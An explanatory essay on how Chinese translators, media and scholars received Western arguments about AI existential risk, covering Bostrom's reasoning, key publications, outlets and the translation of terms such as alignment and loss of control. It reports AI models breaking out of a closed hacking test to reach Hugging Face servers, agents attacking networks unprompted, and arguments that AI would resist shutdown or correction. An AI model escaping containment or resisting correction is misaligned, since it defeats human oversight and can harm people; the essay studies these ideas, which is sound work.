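# How Chinese-language media and scholars received Western arguments about AI existential risk

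## What are the arguments, and who passes them on in China?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea took its present form in the early 2000s among a small group of philosophers and computer scientists, mostly in the United States and Britain. Their central worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Since about 2015, Chinese translators, journalists, philosophers and scientists have passed the idea on, disputed it, and sometimes used it in ways its originators did not have in mind. They translate "existential risk" in several ways, including 生存风险. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community views and discusses safety.

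### The argument

Versions differ, but most run through five steps.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability in nearly every field.
2. High ability does not bring good goals with it.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources, and to resist people who want to switch it off or change it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what people want. This is the problem of alignment.
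5. A system of this kind could therefore take control away from people for good, and human extinction is one way that could end.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes chess computers, which are good at only one thing, and corporations, which Bostrom thought were too loosely joined to count as a single intellect. He expected rapid change once machines reached roughly human level, because they could improve their own hardware and source code, and he thought the last stretch might take days rather than years. Later writers use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI builds better AI and "intelligence explosion" for the sudden rise in ability that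 might follow.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, answers the common objection that such a clever machine would also know how to behave. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis can hold even if there are objective moral truths, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty would let it grasp them. The thesis concerns which minds are logically possible and leaves open how easily anyone could build a particular one.

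The step about resources and resistance rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, an idea he credits largely to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. A machine with a goal that lies in the future can act to achieve it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to protect the goal itself, because if the goal changes, the machine will stop working toward the original one. This is also why alignment looks so hard to researchers. If designers get the goal wrong, a sufficiently capable system has a reason to stop them from correcting it.

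In the 2003 paper, Bostrom illustrates the argument with a superintelligence that a well-meaning team has mistakenly designed with only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine isn't hostile to anyone, but it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The goal is deliberately silly, since the reasoning doesn't depend on what the goal is. People who accept these premises can disagree about policy. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that humanity would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other dangers. Many people who accept the same premises now ask for a slowdown.

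Critics have concentrated on instrumental convergence. The argument requires power to be so useful that a machine would keep gathering it until people had none left, a much stronger claim than the easily granted one that a little more money or computing power helps with most goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examined the leading defences, including the mathematical theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, and found that none establishes the thesis in the strong form required. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a machine may gain more from specialised work on its particular goal than from general power, and replies that massive power could still bring enough extra benefit over a moderate amount to be worth seeking. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), earlier criticism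 of this kind leaves the thesis unproved but does not refute it. The same paper adds two further conditions for a catastrophe: developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before release, and superhuman systems that seek power could do catastrophic harm. The argument is therefore serious but incomplete, and it gives poor support to any precise probability of disaster.

One incident bears on the modest version of the claim. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a hacking test in a closed environment, had broken out to the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. The models got round a restriction and found their own internet access in pursuit of a narrow goal, but this does not amount to a drive for unlimited power. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets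 out of control?"; Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), published on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, retold the paperclip story to explain the case.

Besides Bostrom and Omohundro, the best-known Western authors are the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. More recent ones are Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The argument now has backers at the top of the industry. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has reprinted.

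### The Chinese channels

The authority of a text in China's official media depends mainly on who issues it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses a ranking from the former CIA analyst Alice Miller and the scholar Michael Swaine, in which leaders' speeches and ministry statements carry the most authority. Editorials in the *People's Daily* follow closely because the newspaper represents the Party's Central Committee. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* places the *People's Daily*, the news agency Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV in the top tier of outlets, with papers such as the *Economic Daily* a level below. The *Global Times* ranks lower still. This mass-market paper belongs to the *People's Daily* but does not speak for it, and foreign reporters have often mistaken it for the voice of the government.

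Party bodies also publish under invented names. China Media Project's *the repetition complex* (2025) explains that Zhong Caiwen, the byline on economics articles in the *People's Daily*, is a joint pen name of writing groups at the Central Propaganda Department and the Party's financial commission. Insiders recognise such names by their sound. A pen name does not prove that the top leaders approved an article. Swaine once called these articles quasi-authoritative, but later moved one well-known series down to the better class of non-authoritative sources. Zhong Yan looks like such a name, and so does Qing Yuan (青原), the byline on *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance in the printed *Qiushi*. Neither name is on China Media Project's list, so it is safer to judge both texts by where they appeared, and the printed journal outranks its website.

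Below the central Party media are state-owned outlets that behave more like ordinary newspapers, the best known of which is The Paper (澎湃新闻) in Shanghai. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Calvin Duff (2026) collected more than 60 mainland items about four Western essays on superintelligence. The Paper had covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank had discussed a third, but these were the only responses from state-affiliated bodies. Technology and finance media, including Sina Finance and the Chinese financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), gave the essays much more coverage. These media can publish long, accurate accounts of AI risk, within limits. Wall Street News ran a nearly complete translation of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

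Duff rated AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two large accounts on the messaging platform WeChat, as the best sources. Millions of people follow each of them, and mainstream sites often republish their articles. Readers debate the arguments on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site, where threads on *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and threads on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. These numbers are modest for a country of 1.4 billion people. Duff suggests that the readers may include officials and staff at Chinese AI companies, which is plausible, but view counts don't show who the readers are.

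Lower-ranked outlets do not always have more freedom. In *Between the Lines*, Emma Lupano studied ten years of Chinese opinion articles, looking for degrees of flexibility in both institutional and commercial outlets as restrictions grew. Academic journals have a narrower readership than any of these outlets and more room for sustained argument, and philosophers and computer scientists have published most of their longer work on superintelligence there.

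Some of those scholars also advise the government, and through them an argument can influence regulation. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes policy as passing through four porous layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which academics, journalists and companies debate solutions, and the bureaucracies that draft the text. Most of the work on AI rules up to 2023 took place in the last two layers. For example, the tech company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes", and regulators used the term in a binding 2022 regulation. Influential participants include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Others run state-backed laboratories, as Zhou Bowen does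 in Shanghai.

### How to read a public statement

All these people publish under censorship. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that experts generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet reached a clear position, experts have considerable room to comment on their own field, so what they say gives some indication of what they think. Sheehan found the same pattern in regulation. There is almost no room to debate the status of Taiwan, but he found discussion of AI rules unusually open, perhaps because the questions were new and technical and no ministry had spent decades defending a stake in them.

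Official statements have made it harder to tell what Chinese scientists believe about loss of control. An official AI safety framework first described an explicit future loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A scientist who warned of loss of control in 2021 had no such statements to repeat, but one who gives the same warning in late 2026 may believe it or may be echoing Xi, and we can't tell which from the words alone. Doubters may also stay silent to avoid contradicting the official position, so their silence is now weak evidence that they agree.

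The audience also bears on whether a warning is sincere. A speaker who gives a warning in English at an international forum might be trying to persuade foreigners that China is a responsible partner. A talk given in Chinese to a Chinese audience, with no English version and no publicity abroad, mainly affects Chinese opinion and cannot serve that purpose, so the speaker has one less motive to be insincere.

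A speaker may also warn about AI risk to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists, which is more likely when their interest in the subject is recent and shallow. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has a commercial reason to stress the danger because he is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. A long record of similar remarks, or money spent on safety research, is better evidence of sincere concern than any one speech.

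Low-ranking media are still useful for judging what debate is acceptable. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that they give a daily indication of its bounds, and that when a story later disappears, observers know it went too far.

### Reception and reframing

Reception here means passing on an argument with its premises and conclusion still recognisable, whether or not one agrees with it. In January 2026, a day after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", AI Era gave its followers a summary that Duff judged faithful and earnest. It included the essay's warning that humanity is about to gain powers beyond its imagination.

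Reframing keeps an argument's subject, and perhaps some of its premises, but applies them to a different question. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published another essay, calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the *Global Times* had responded with an editorial calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The editorial changed the question from whether people can control a machine to which country gets to build it. Four days after that report, the paper's English edition published *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which granted that there are legitimate safety concerns but attributed the executives' appeal to a wish to keep their hold on the market. By Miller's ranking, neither piece commits the leadership to anything, and the English one mainly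 shows what its editors want foreigners to read.

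## How did the arguments first reach Chinese readers, from 2015 to 2022?

The warnings first reached Chinese readers as statements by famous people. In late 2014 Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Some Chinese internet users were already discussing the ethics of AI. The earliest WeChat and Zhihu posts collected for *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) date from November 2014. Within months, Chinese readers could also find the reasoning behind the warnings in a book and a very long blog post.

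### 2015: a book, a blog post and a conference stage

CITIC Press, which belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in February 2015, less than a year after the English original, in a translation by Zhang Tiwei (张体伟) and Zhang Yuqing (张玉青). Their title, 《超级智能》, is literal, and the subtitle (roughly "roadmap, dangers and coping strategies") is close to Bostrom's "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". The book sets out the argument of his earlier papers at length and then discusses how the makers of a superintelligence could control it, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals.

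The following month, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, interviewed Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Li asked about the demon remark. Gates recommended Bostrom's book and said he did not understand how people could fail to see how big the problem was. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, also used praise from Gates and Musk to advertise the book. But Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said the same month that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

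Far more people probably came across the argument through a two-part essay on superintelligence that the American blogger Tim Urban published in January 2015. Within weeks, a translator using the pen name 谢熊猫君 (roughly "Mr Panda Xie") posted a Chinese version on Zhihu, in answer to a user who had asked why celebrities such as Gates, Musk and Hawking were warning people about AI. Other sites and WeChat accounts reposted it widely, under titles predicting immortality or extinction within the reader's lifetime.

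Urban took much of his reasoning from Bostrom. He explained the difference between narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence, and cited a survey of experts whose median guess for human-level AI was 2040. He replaced the paperclip machine with a robot that practises writing friendly notes by hand, kills everyone on Earth, and carries on writing notes. The Chinese version keeps the argument but calls the robot "Old Wang next door" (隔壁老王), a stock figure in Chinese internet jokes. Urban also gave immortality almost as much space as extinction, so a reader could come away more excited than alarmed.

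A less accessible text shows how much this packaging mattered. Yudkowsky's institute in California hosts a complete Chinese translation of his chapter on AI as a global risk, made from a manuscript dated August 2006. It opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI so far is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky argues that hardly anyone would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, so we should fear the person who is sure the button does something else. The translation is closer to the original argument than anything a celebrity said, but it contains no jokes and is hosted on a foreign website, without a Chinese publisher.

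### 2016 to 2019: AlphaGo, Hawking and the two Mas

AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Go comes from China, and many players had thought computers were still years away from beating the best humans at it. Kai-Fu Lee, a start-up investor and former head of Google China, wrote in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched the match, and compared its effect to that of the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

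In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, at Wuzhen in eastern China and won all three games. Ke said it had become like a god of Go. Few people in China could watch live, because censors had told websites not to carry the match, according to a leaked instruction. The censors gave no reason, but Google's poor relations with Beijing are a likelier explanation than a wish to hide the dangers of AI, which the press continued to discuss.

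The matches made fast progress believable, which supported the first step of the argument but had no bearing on the others. AlphaGo was good at only one thing, like the chess computers that Bostrom had excluded from his definition, and it did what its makers wanted. Lee's comparison also suggests a different lesson, since the United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up. Two months after the match at Wuzhen, the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

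The subject also appeared in pop music. In "A.I. Love", the singer Wang Leehom imagined an artificial partner whose only drawback was that nobody should challenge it at Go. He also repeatedly asked, "where do ethics go?"

Hawking was the most popular Western figure making these arguments. He opened an account on the microblogging site Weibo in April 2016 and gained millions of followers within days. On 27 April 2017 he spoke by video to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing, a gathering of technology companies. He told the audience that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that it could end human civilisation unless people learned to avoid the risks. Chinese news sites published the full speech, often under headlines about the end of civilisation.

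Several Chinese technologists sent Hawking questions. Kai-Fu Lee noted that Hawking often spoke about restraining AI, but said that restraining people was harder, and asked how society should restrain internet giants that profit from their users' data. His question moved the discussion from controlling AI to regulating the companies that own it. In his book the next year, Lee wrote that nothing in current technology led to superintelligence and that the real crisis would be unemployment and inequality. Hawking's warnings continued to circulate. An AI ethics website at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) carries the English text of "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", an essay from his last book.

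The next major book on the subject, *Life 3.0* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had a gentler cover. Its English subtitle is "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and the subtitle of the 2018 Chinese edition, translated by Wang Jieshu (汪婕舒), is "the evolution and rebirth of humanity" (人类的进化与重生). Tegmark describes some futures in which AI wipes people out and others in which life spreads through the galaxy, but the Chinese subtitle reflects only the hopeful side. Also in 2018, in *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated an essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, one of the Chinese philosophers who had begun to write their own replies.

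Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposed four ethical principles for AI in May 2018, the highest of which was that AI must be safe and controllable. The wording resembles Bostrom's concern, but Li's example was a hacker turning a driverless car into a weapon. Tencent's research institute, the most prolific account in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's WeChat sample, wrote that a new technology is neither good nor bad in itself. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences concluded in a talk that whether AI was an angel or a demon depended on human beings.

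This "double-edged sword" answer was typical of WeChat authors who saw both good and bad in AI. It sounds like agreement with the warnings but leaves out their most distinctive claim. If everything depends on how people use AI, good intentions and good laws are enough. But in Bostrom's example, a well-meaning team still loses control because it has specified the wrong goal.

Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, said he did not think AI was a threat when he met Musk on stage at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. The Chinese press called the event the "dialogue of the two Mas" (双马对话), because Musk's Chinese name begins with the same character as Ma's. Ma, who said he was not a technology person, argued that people had invented computers but no computer had ever invented a person, and that humans could not make something smarter than themselves. Musk strongly disagreed and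 said that people might one day be to AI what chimpanzees are to people. Ma preferred to talk about education and a twelve-hour working week.

Musk and Ma agreed about little except the danger of falling birth rates. Ma's argument is weak, because people can build machines that outperform them. AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Ke Jie, but AlphaGo did. Still, the event gives some indication of what could be said publicly in China. A foreign businessman told a government-backed conference in Shanghai that machines would far surpass people, the press reported it, and China's best-known entrepreneur was free to laugh it off.

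Ng and Lee thought superintelligence too distant to worry about, and Ma thought it impossible. None of these businessmen addressed the part of the argument about whether a very capable machine would have good goals or let people correct it. All of them ran, funded or worked for companies that were selling AI.

### 2020 to 2022: from general readers to researchers

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, argues in *Human Compatible* that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He reasons that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask, and to let them switch it off. CITIC Press published the Chinese edition in 2020, translated by Zhang Yi (张羿). The English subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". The Chinese title is 《AI新生》, or "AI: New Life", and its subtitle refers not to control but to cracking the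 code of human–machine coexistence, "humanity's last big problem".

The Chinese endorsements of the translation mattered more than the subtitle. They came from Huang Tiejun, who then headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired it. The academy was one of China's leading AI laboratories. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of human-level AI with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference.

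In 2021 Huang, Gao Wen and colleagues published an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. They based their summary of possible approaches to alignment on *Superintelligence* and also cited *Life 3.0*. Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, so six years after CITIC published Bostrom's book, its ideas had reached government advisers. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that AGI risk had received relatively little attention in China.

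*The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, had a Chinese edition by 2022. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, higher than any other single danger he considers. The Chinese title, 《危崖》, means a dangerous cliff, and the subtitle keeps both "existential risk" and "the future of humanity", so the publisher did not soften the warning. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which deals mostly with how machine learning goes wrong in practice, came out in Chinese only in 2023, as 《人机对齐》, with a subtitle about teaching AI human values.

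The covers of the Chinese editions of Tegmark's and Russell's books sound more hopeful than the originals, while those of Bostrom's and Ord's are as grim as in English. Publishers everywhere change subtitles to sell books, so two cheerful ones are weak evidence of political pressure.

By this time some of the translators were specialists. By early 2022 Concordia, which promotes AI safety with a focus on China, had finished what it described as the country's first lecture series on alignment. The speakers included Tegmark, Christian and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Concordia translated several technical works to publicise the series. A volunteer, Xiaohu Zhu, translated the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research. These texts had far fewer readers than Urban's essay, but those readers were more likely to build AI systems.

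Translating a book doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it. *Superintelligence* also has a traditional-character edition, 《超智慧》, translated by 唐澄暐. A librarian who recommended it on a Hong Kong government reading site in 2025 admitted to never having thought seriously about the question before, having assumed that superintelligent machines were decades away. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the librarian's mind.

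### Marginal, or merely outnumbered?

The largest study of Chinese writing about AI in these years, *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020), compared articles on WeChat with those on People's Daily Online, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. The two were similar, though the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. On both, companies and government bodies dominated the discussion, which was strongly positive and mostly about AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

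Their method affects what we can learn about existential risk from this result. They used a topic model, a statistical technique that groups words that tend to occur together into "topics" and estimates each topic's share of each article. The shares for an article add up to one. The researchers then grouped related topics into frames, such as an economic frame or a social and ethical one, and added up their shares. An article with 0.3 in one economic topic and 0.2 in another would score 0.5 on the economic frame. To measure tone, they divided the number of positive words by the number of negative words plus one, to avoid dividing by zero.

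This method is good at finding what most articles are about but bad at finding rare subjects. The researchers removed uncommon words before running the model, as is normal, and a subject has to come up fairly often to form a topic. If one article in a hundred had warned of human extinction, the model could easily have missed all 1,400 of them. An enthusiastic article with one frightening paragraph would still count as positive. The study therefore shows that catastrophe was not a main theme, but some articles may still have discussed it.

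It does show one difference between the two outlets. The researchers could calculate an average for the social and ethical frame on WeChat but not on People's Daily Online, where they found no prevalent topic that belonged in that frame. So ethical worries of every kind were marginal in the Party newspaper's online coverage, and extinction can hardly have received more attention.

News coverage of AI was similarly optimistic outside China. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies of AI in the news, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues found mostly positive judgements and an economic angle. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German research centre CAIS, lists the Chinese study among several from around the world with similar results. Censorship and propaganda may well have made Chinese coverage more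 positive, but coverage was much the same where journalists did not answer to a propaganda department.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer looked at the minority of texts that did discuss the ethics of AI and found a much darker mood. They searched posts up to the end of 2020 for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", discarded duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, and classified 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts by hand.

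| Overall judgement of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly risky | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both risks and benefits | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No judgement | 28.1% | 6.5% |

A search for "ethics" finds people who are worried, so these figures don't measure Chinese opinion in general, but they do show what those people worried about. "Concerns for humanity" made up 10.3% of the concerns on WeChat and 9.1% on Zhihu. This category includes machines that surpass and threaten the human race, but also the loss of human warmth in places such as hospitals and schools. Some fears about loss of control fell under human autonomy, a category that made up 7.4% of concerns on WeChat and 9.4% on Zhihu. In that category, Zhihu users often imagined a self-aware AI that manipulates people. Even if all the concerns in both categories had been about loss of control, and they certainly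 were not, they would have made up less than a fifth of the total on either platform. WeChat authors wrote more often about legal responsibility, privacy and bias.

The two groups also drew on different sources. Nearly half of the WeChat articles came from researchers in AI ethics and governance. WeChat authors often cited books including *Superintelligence*, although the set of principles they cited most was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Most Zhihu authors were members of the public, and they rarely cited foreign scholarship. They mentioned *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, especially when they wrote about threats to humanity. Fears of machines overtaking people were particularly common there before 2018, but one user wrote in 2014 that he wasn't afraid, because a civilisation that wanted to last 100,000 years would probably have to move from carbon bodies to silicon ones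 anyway.

On social media, the warnings are better described as outnumbered than as marginal. Anyone who looked for them could find them in good translations and with famous supporters, and scholars routinely cited them. But critical discussion was a small part of the mostly enthusiastic coverage of AI, and the warnings were a small part of that discussion. In the official press, they could fairly be called marginal.

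Criticism of AI in China often focused on more immediate problems than existential risk. Chinese media outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, and *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024) treats AI as a subject on which journalists have some room to be critical under an authoritarian government. Other writers thought AI was not intelligent enough to fear. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* translates a collection of AI blunders compiled by a humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers. The collection's title puns on the Chinese words for "intelligence" and "intellectual disability".

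The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* describes how the *People's Daily* attacked the news app Toutiao, whose software chose articles only by whether they would attract users. This closely resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that pursues one crude goal at everyone else's expense, but the newspaper was complaining about what people were reading.

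## What happens to the key terms in Chinese?

Translators of these books and essays had to find Chinese words for ideas that English speakers had only recently named. They coined compounds for some ideas and, for others, used words that Chinese speakers already applied to cars or food. Most of the choices are reasonable, but several of the words have a second meaning, and a reader who picks the wrong one will misunderstand what the text is about. Foreign analysts face the same problem when they translate Chinese texts into English.

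| English term | Chinese | Pinyin | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 生存风险 | shēngcún fēngxiǎn | survival risk |
| | 生存性风险 | shēngcúnxìng fēngxiǎn | survival-type risk |
| | 存在风险 | cúnzài fēngxiǎn | existence risk, or "there is a risk" |
| Extinction | 灭绝 | mièjué | dying out completely |
| Alignment | 对齐 | duìqí | lining up |
| | 价值对齐 | jiàzhí duìqí | lining up values |
| | 人机对齐 | rénjī duìqí | lining up human and machine |
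| Loss of control | 失控 | shīkòng | losing control |
| Controllable | 可控 | kěkòng | can be controlled |
| Safety or security | 安全 | ānquán | calm and whole |
| AGI | 通用人工智能 | tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng | all-purpose artificial intelligence |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸 | zhìnéng bàozhà | intelligence blowing up |
| | 智能爆发 | zhìnéng bàofā | intelligence bursting out |
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进 | dìguī zìwǒ gǎijìn | recursive self-improvement |
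| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | chāojí zhìnéng | super intelligence |

### Existential risk and extinction

The term 生存风险 ("survival risk") fits extinction well, but it doesn't fit an existential catastrophe that leaves people alive, such as being ruled by a machine they can never remove. However, Chinese readers can immediately see that the term is about staying alive, whereas "existential" makes many English readers think of French philosophy.

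Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found the term 生存风险 by searching for the Chinese term for AGI and noting related words. They looked mainly for statements by officials and by academics who advise them, which suggests that people in these groups use the term. Business writers also use 生存风险 for the risk that a company will fail.

The Chinese edition of Ord's *The Precipice* has 生存性风险 in its subtitle. The extra character, 性, works much like the English ending "-al" and makes the phrase look more like a technical term. 存在风险 is the most literal version, because 存在 is the "existence" in "existentialism", but 存在 is also the ordinary verb for "there is". The phrase usually just means "there is a risk", as it might in a notice about a faulty lift, so it is nearly useless as a search term.

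Other writers use 灭绝, the ordinary word for the extinction of a species. Its meaning is clear, but it doesn't cover catastrophes that leave survivors.

Searching official English texts for "existential" can mislead, because the word may not match the Chinese. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) cites an official Chinese document whose English version calls the survival of civilisation an "existential issue". The Chinese adjective is 现实 (xiànshí), which means "actual" or "realistic". The Chinese sentence does express worry about whether civilisation will survive, but the English wording doesn't prove that Beijing had adopted the Western concept.

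The survival at stake is sometimes that of AI systems rather than humans. In a 2020 passage translated by Wasil and Durgin, the network-security specialist Fang Binxing imagined AI systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

### Alignment

Chinese engineers already knew 对齐, the translation of "alignment", as the word-processing command for lining up text and as office jargon in Chinese technology companies for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Like the English word, it doesn't specify what the machine should line up with.

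The two longer versions each fill part of that gap. 价值对齐 includes the word for values, which suits teaching ethics better than the narrower task of making a system do what its user intended. 人机对齐, the title of the Chinese edition of Christian's book, puts humans and machines on an equal footing, so a reader might think each should adapt to the other. In the original problem, only the machine is supposed to change. Some Chinese scientists think people must change too. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked in 2023 why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans are not kind to other forms of life, and concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence lies with humans.

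Neither version specifies whose values count. The training methods that stop a chatbot from insulting its users can also stop it from discussing subjects the government has banned, and an engineer could accurately call both uses alignment. The same is true in English, but Chinese law requires that chatbots avoid the banned subjects.

### Loss of control

失控 is an everyday word for skidding cars, spreading fires and lost tempers. Many Chinese technology readers also know it as the title of the Chinese edition of *Out of Control*, in which Kevin Kelly admires systems that organise themselves with nobody in charge. So the word is easy to understand, but it doesn't imply that the loss of control is permanent or even serious.

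Recent news coverage uses 失控 ("loss of control") broadly. In *改名大师特朗普，对AI动手了* (roughly "Trump, master of renaming, gets to work on AI"), a 2026 article on the events of that September, the Guangzhou magazine 南风窗 (South Wind Window) used 失控 for the recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked computer networks without instructions to do so. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, described the OpenAI break-out as a 失控 "jailbreak". People ended these incidents and went on running the systems, which they never get the chance to do in Bostrom's argument. A Chinese headline about 失控 is therefore weak evidence that its author accepts the argument, just as an English headline about "rogue AI" would be.

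The opposite of 失控 is 可控, "controllable", which has a much longer history in Chinese technology policy. The word doesn't specify who is in control, but in that policy it has usually meant control by China, as in the stock phrase 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "independent and controllable", which officials use when they want to replace foreign chips and software with Chinese ones.

### Anquan: safety, security or both

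English speakers use "safety" mostly for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Chinese has one ordinary word, 安全, for both. It appears in the words for seat belt, food safety and national security.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) describes the trouble engineers have because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A driverless car that misreads a road sign has a safety problem, while one that an intruder has taken over remotely has a security problem. If the minutes of a review meeting record both as 安全风险, readers can't tell which kind of specialist to call. The paper also cites Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, which later changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The change signalled new priorities in English, but the usual Chinese translation, 人工智能安全研究所, fits both names.

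The paper proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (ānbǎo) for security. It concedes that this will feel uncomfortable, and it probably will, because 安保 normally makes people think of security guards at events such as concerts. China's Cybersecurity Law also uses 安全 for "security" in its title. Engineering papers might adopt the proposal, but officials seem unlikely to rename the law to match.

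#### One official phrase, read twice

In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must ensure AI is 安全、可靠、可控. An AI safety researcher would probably translate this as "safe, reliable and controllable" and understand it as three technical properties: the system does no harm, works as its designers expect, and stops when told to. On that reading, Xi was asking for much the same thing as Russell.

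A national security official could read the same three words differently, taking AI to be secure if hostile states cannot exploit it, reliable if no foreign supplier can cut it off, and controllable if China controls it.

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, prefers the second reading for the years when leaders first used the phrase, because the context suggested that they wanted to protect the state and keep AI under Chinese control, and were not thinking about whether the systems themselves were technically safe. The 2018 speech supports him. The sentence that contains the phrase also mentions safeguarding national security, and elsewhere in the speech Xi called for China to keep core AI technologies firmly in its own hands. Early regulation also fits this reading. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry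 out 安全 evaluations, but Sheehan points out that their purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

The two readings are compatible, since a government can want both to keep a technology out of foreign hands and to be able to switch it off. Evidence of the technical meaning would be a sentence that only makes sense that way. Sheehan finds the first hint of one in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always be under *human* control. Because that wording names humanity as the controller, nobody can read it as a demand for Chinese chips.

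#### How translators cope

Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous and chooses one word where the context makes the meaning clear. The topics a document lists alongside AI can help clarify the meaning. The Party's 2024 Third Plenum decision, for example, placed AI near food, drugs and biosafety. Official translators sometimes use both words. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, translated as "AI safety and security".

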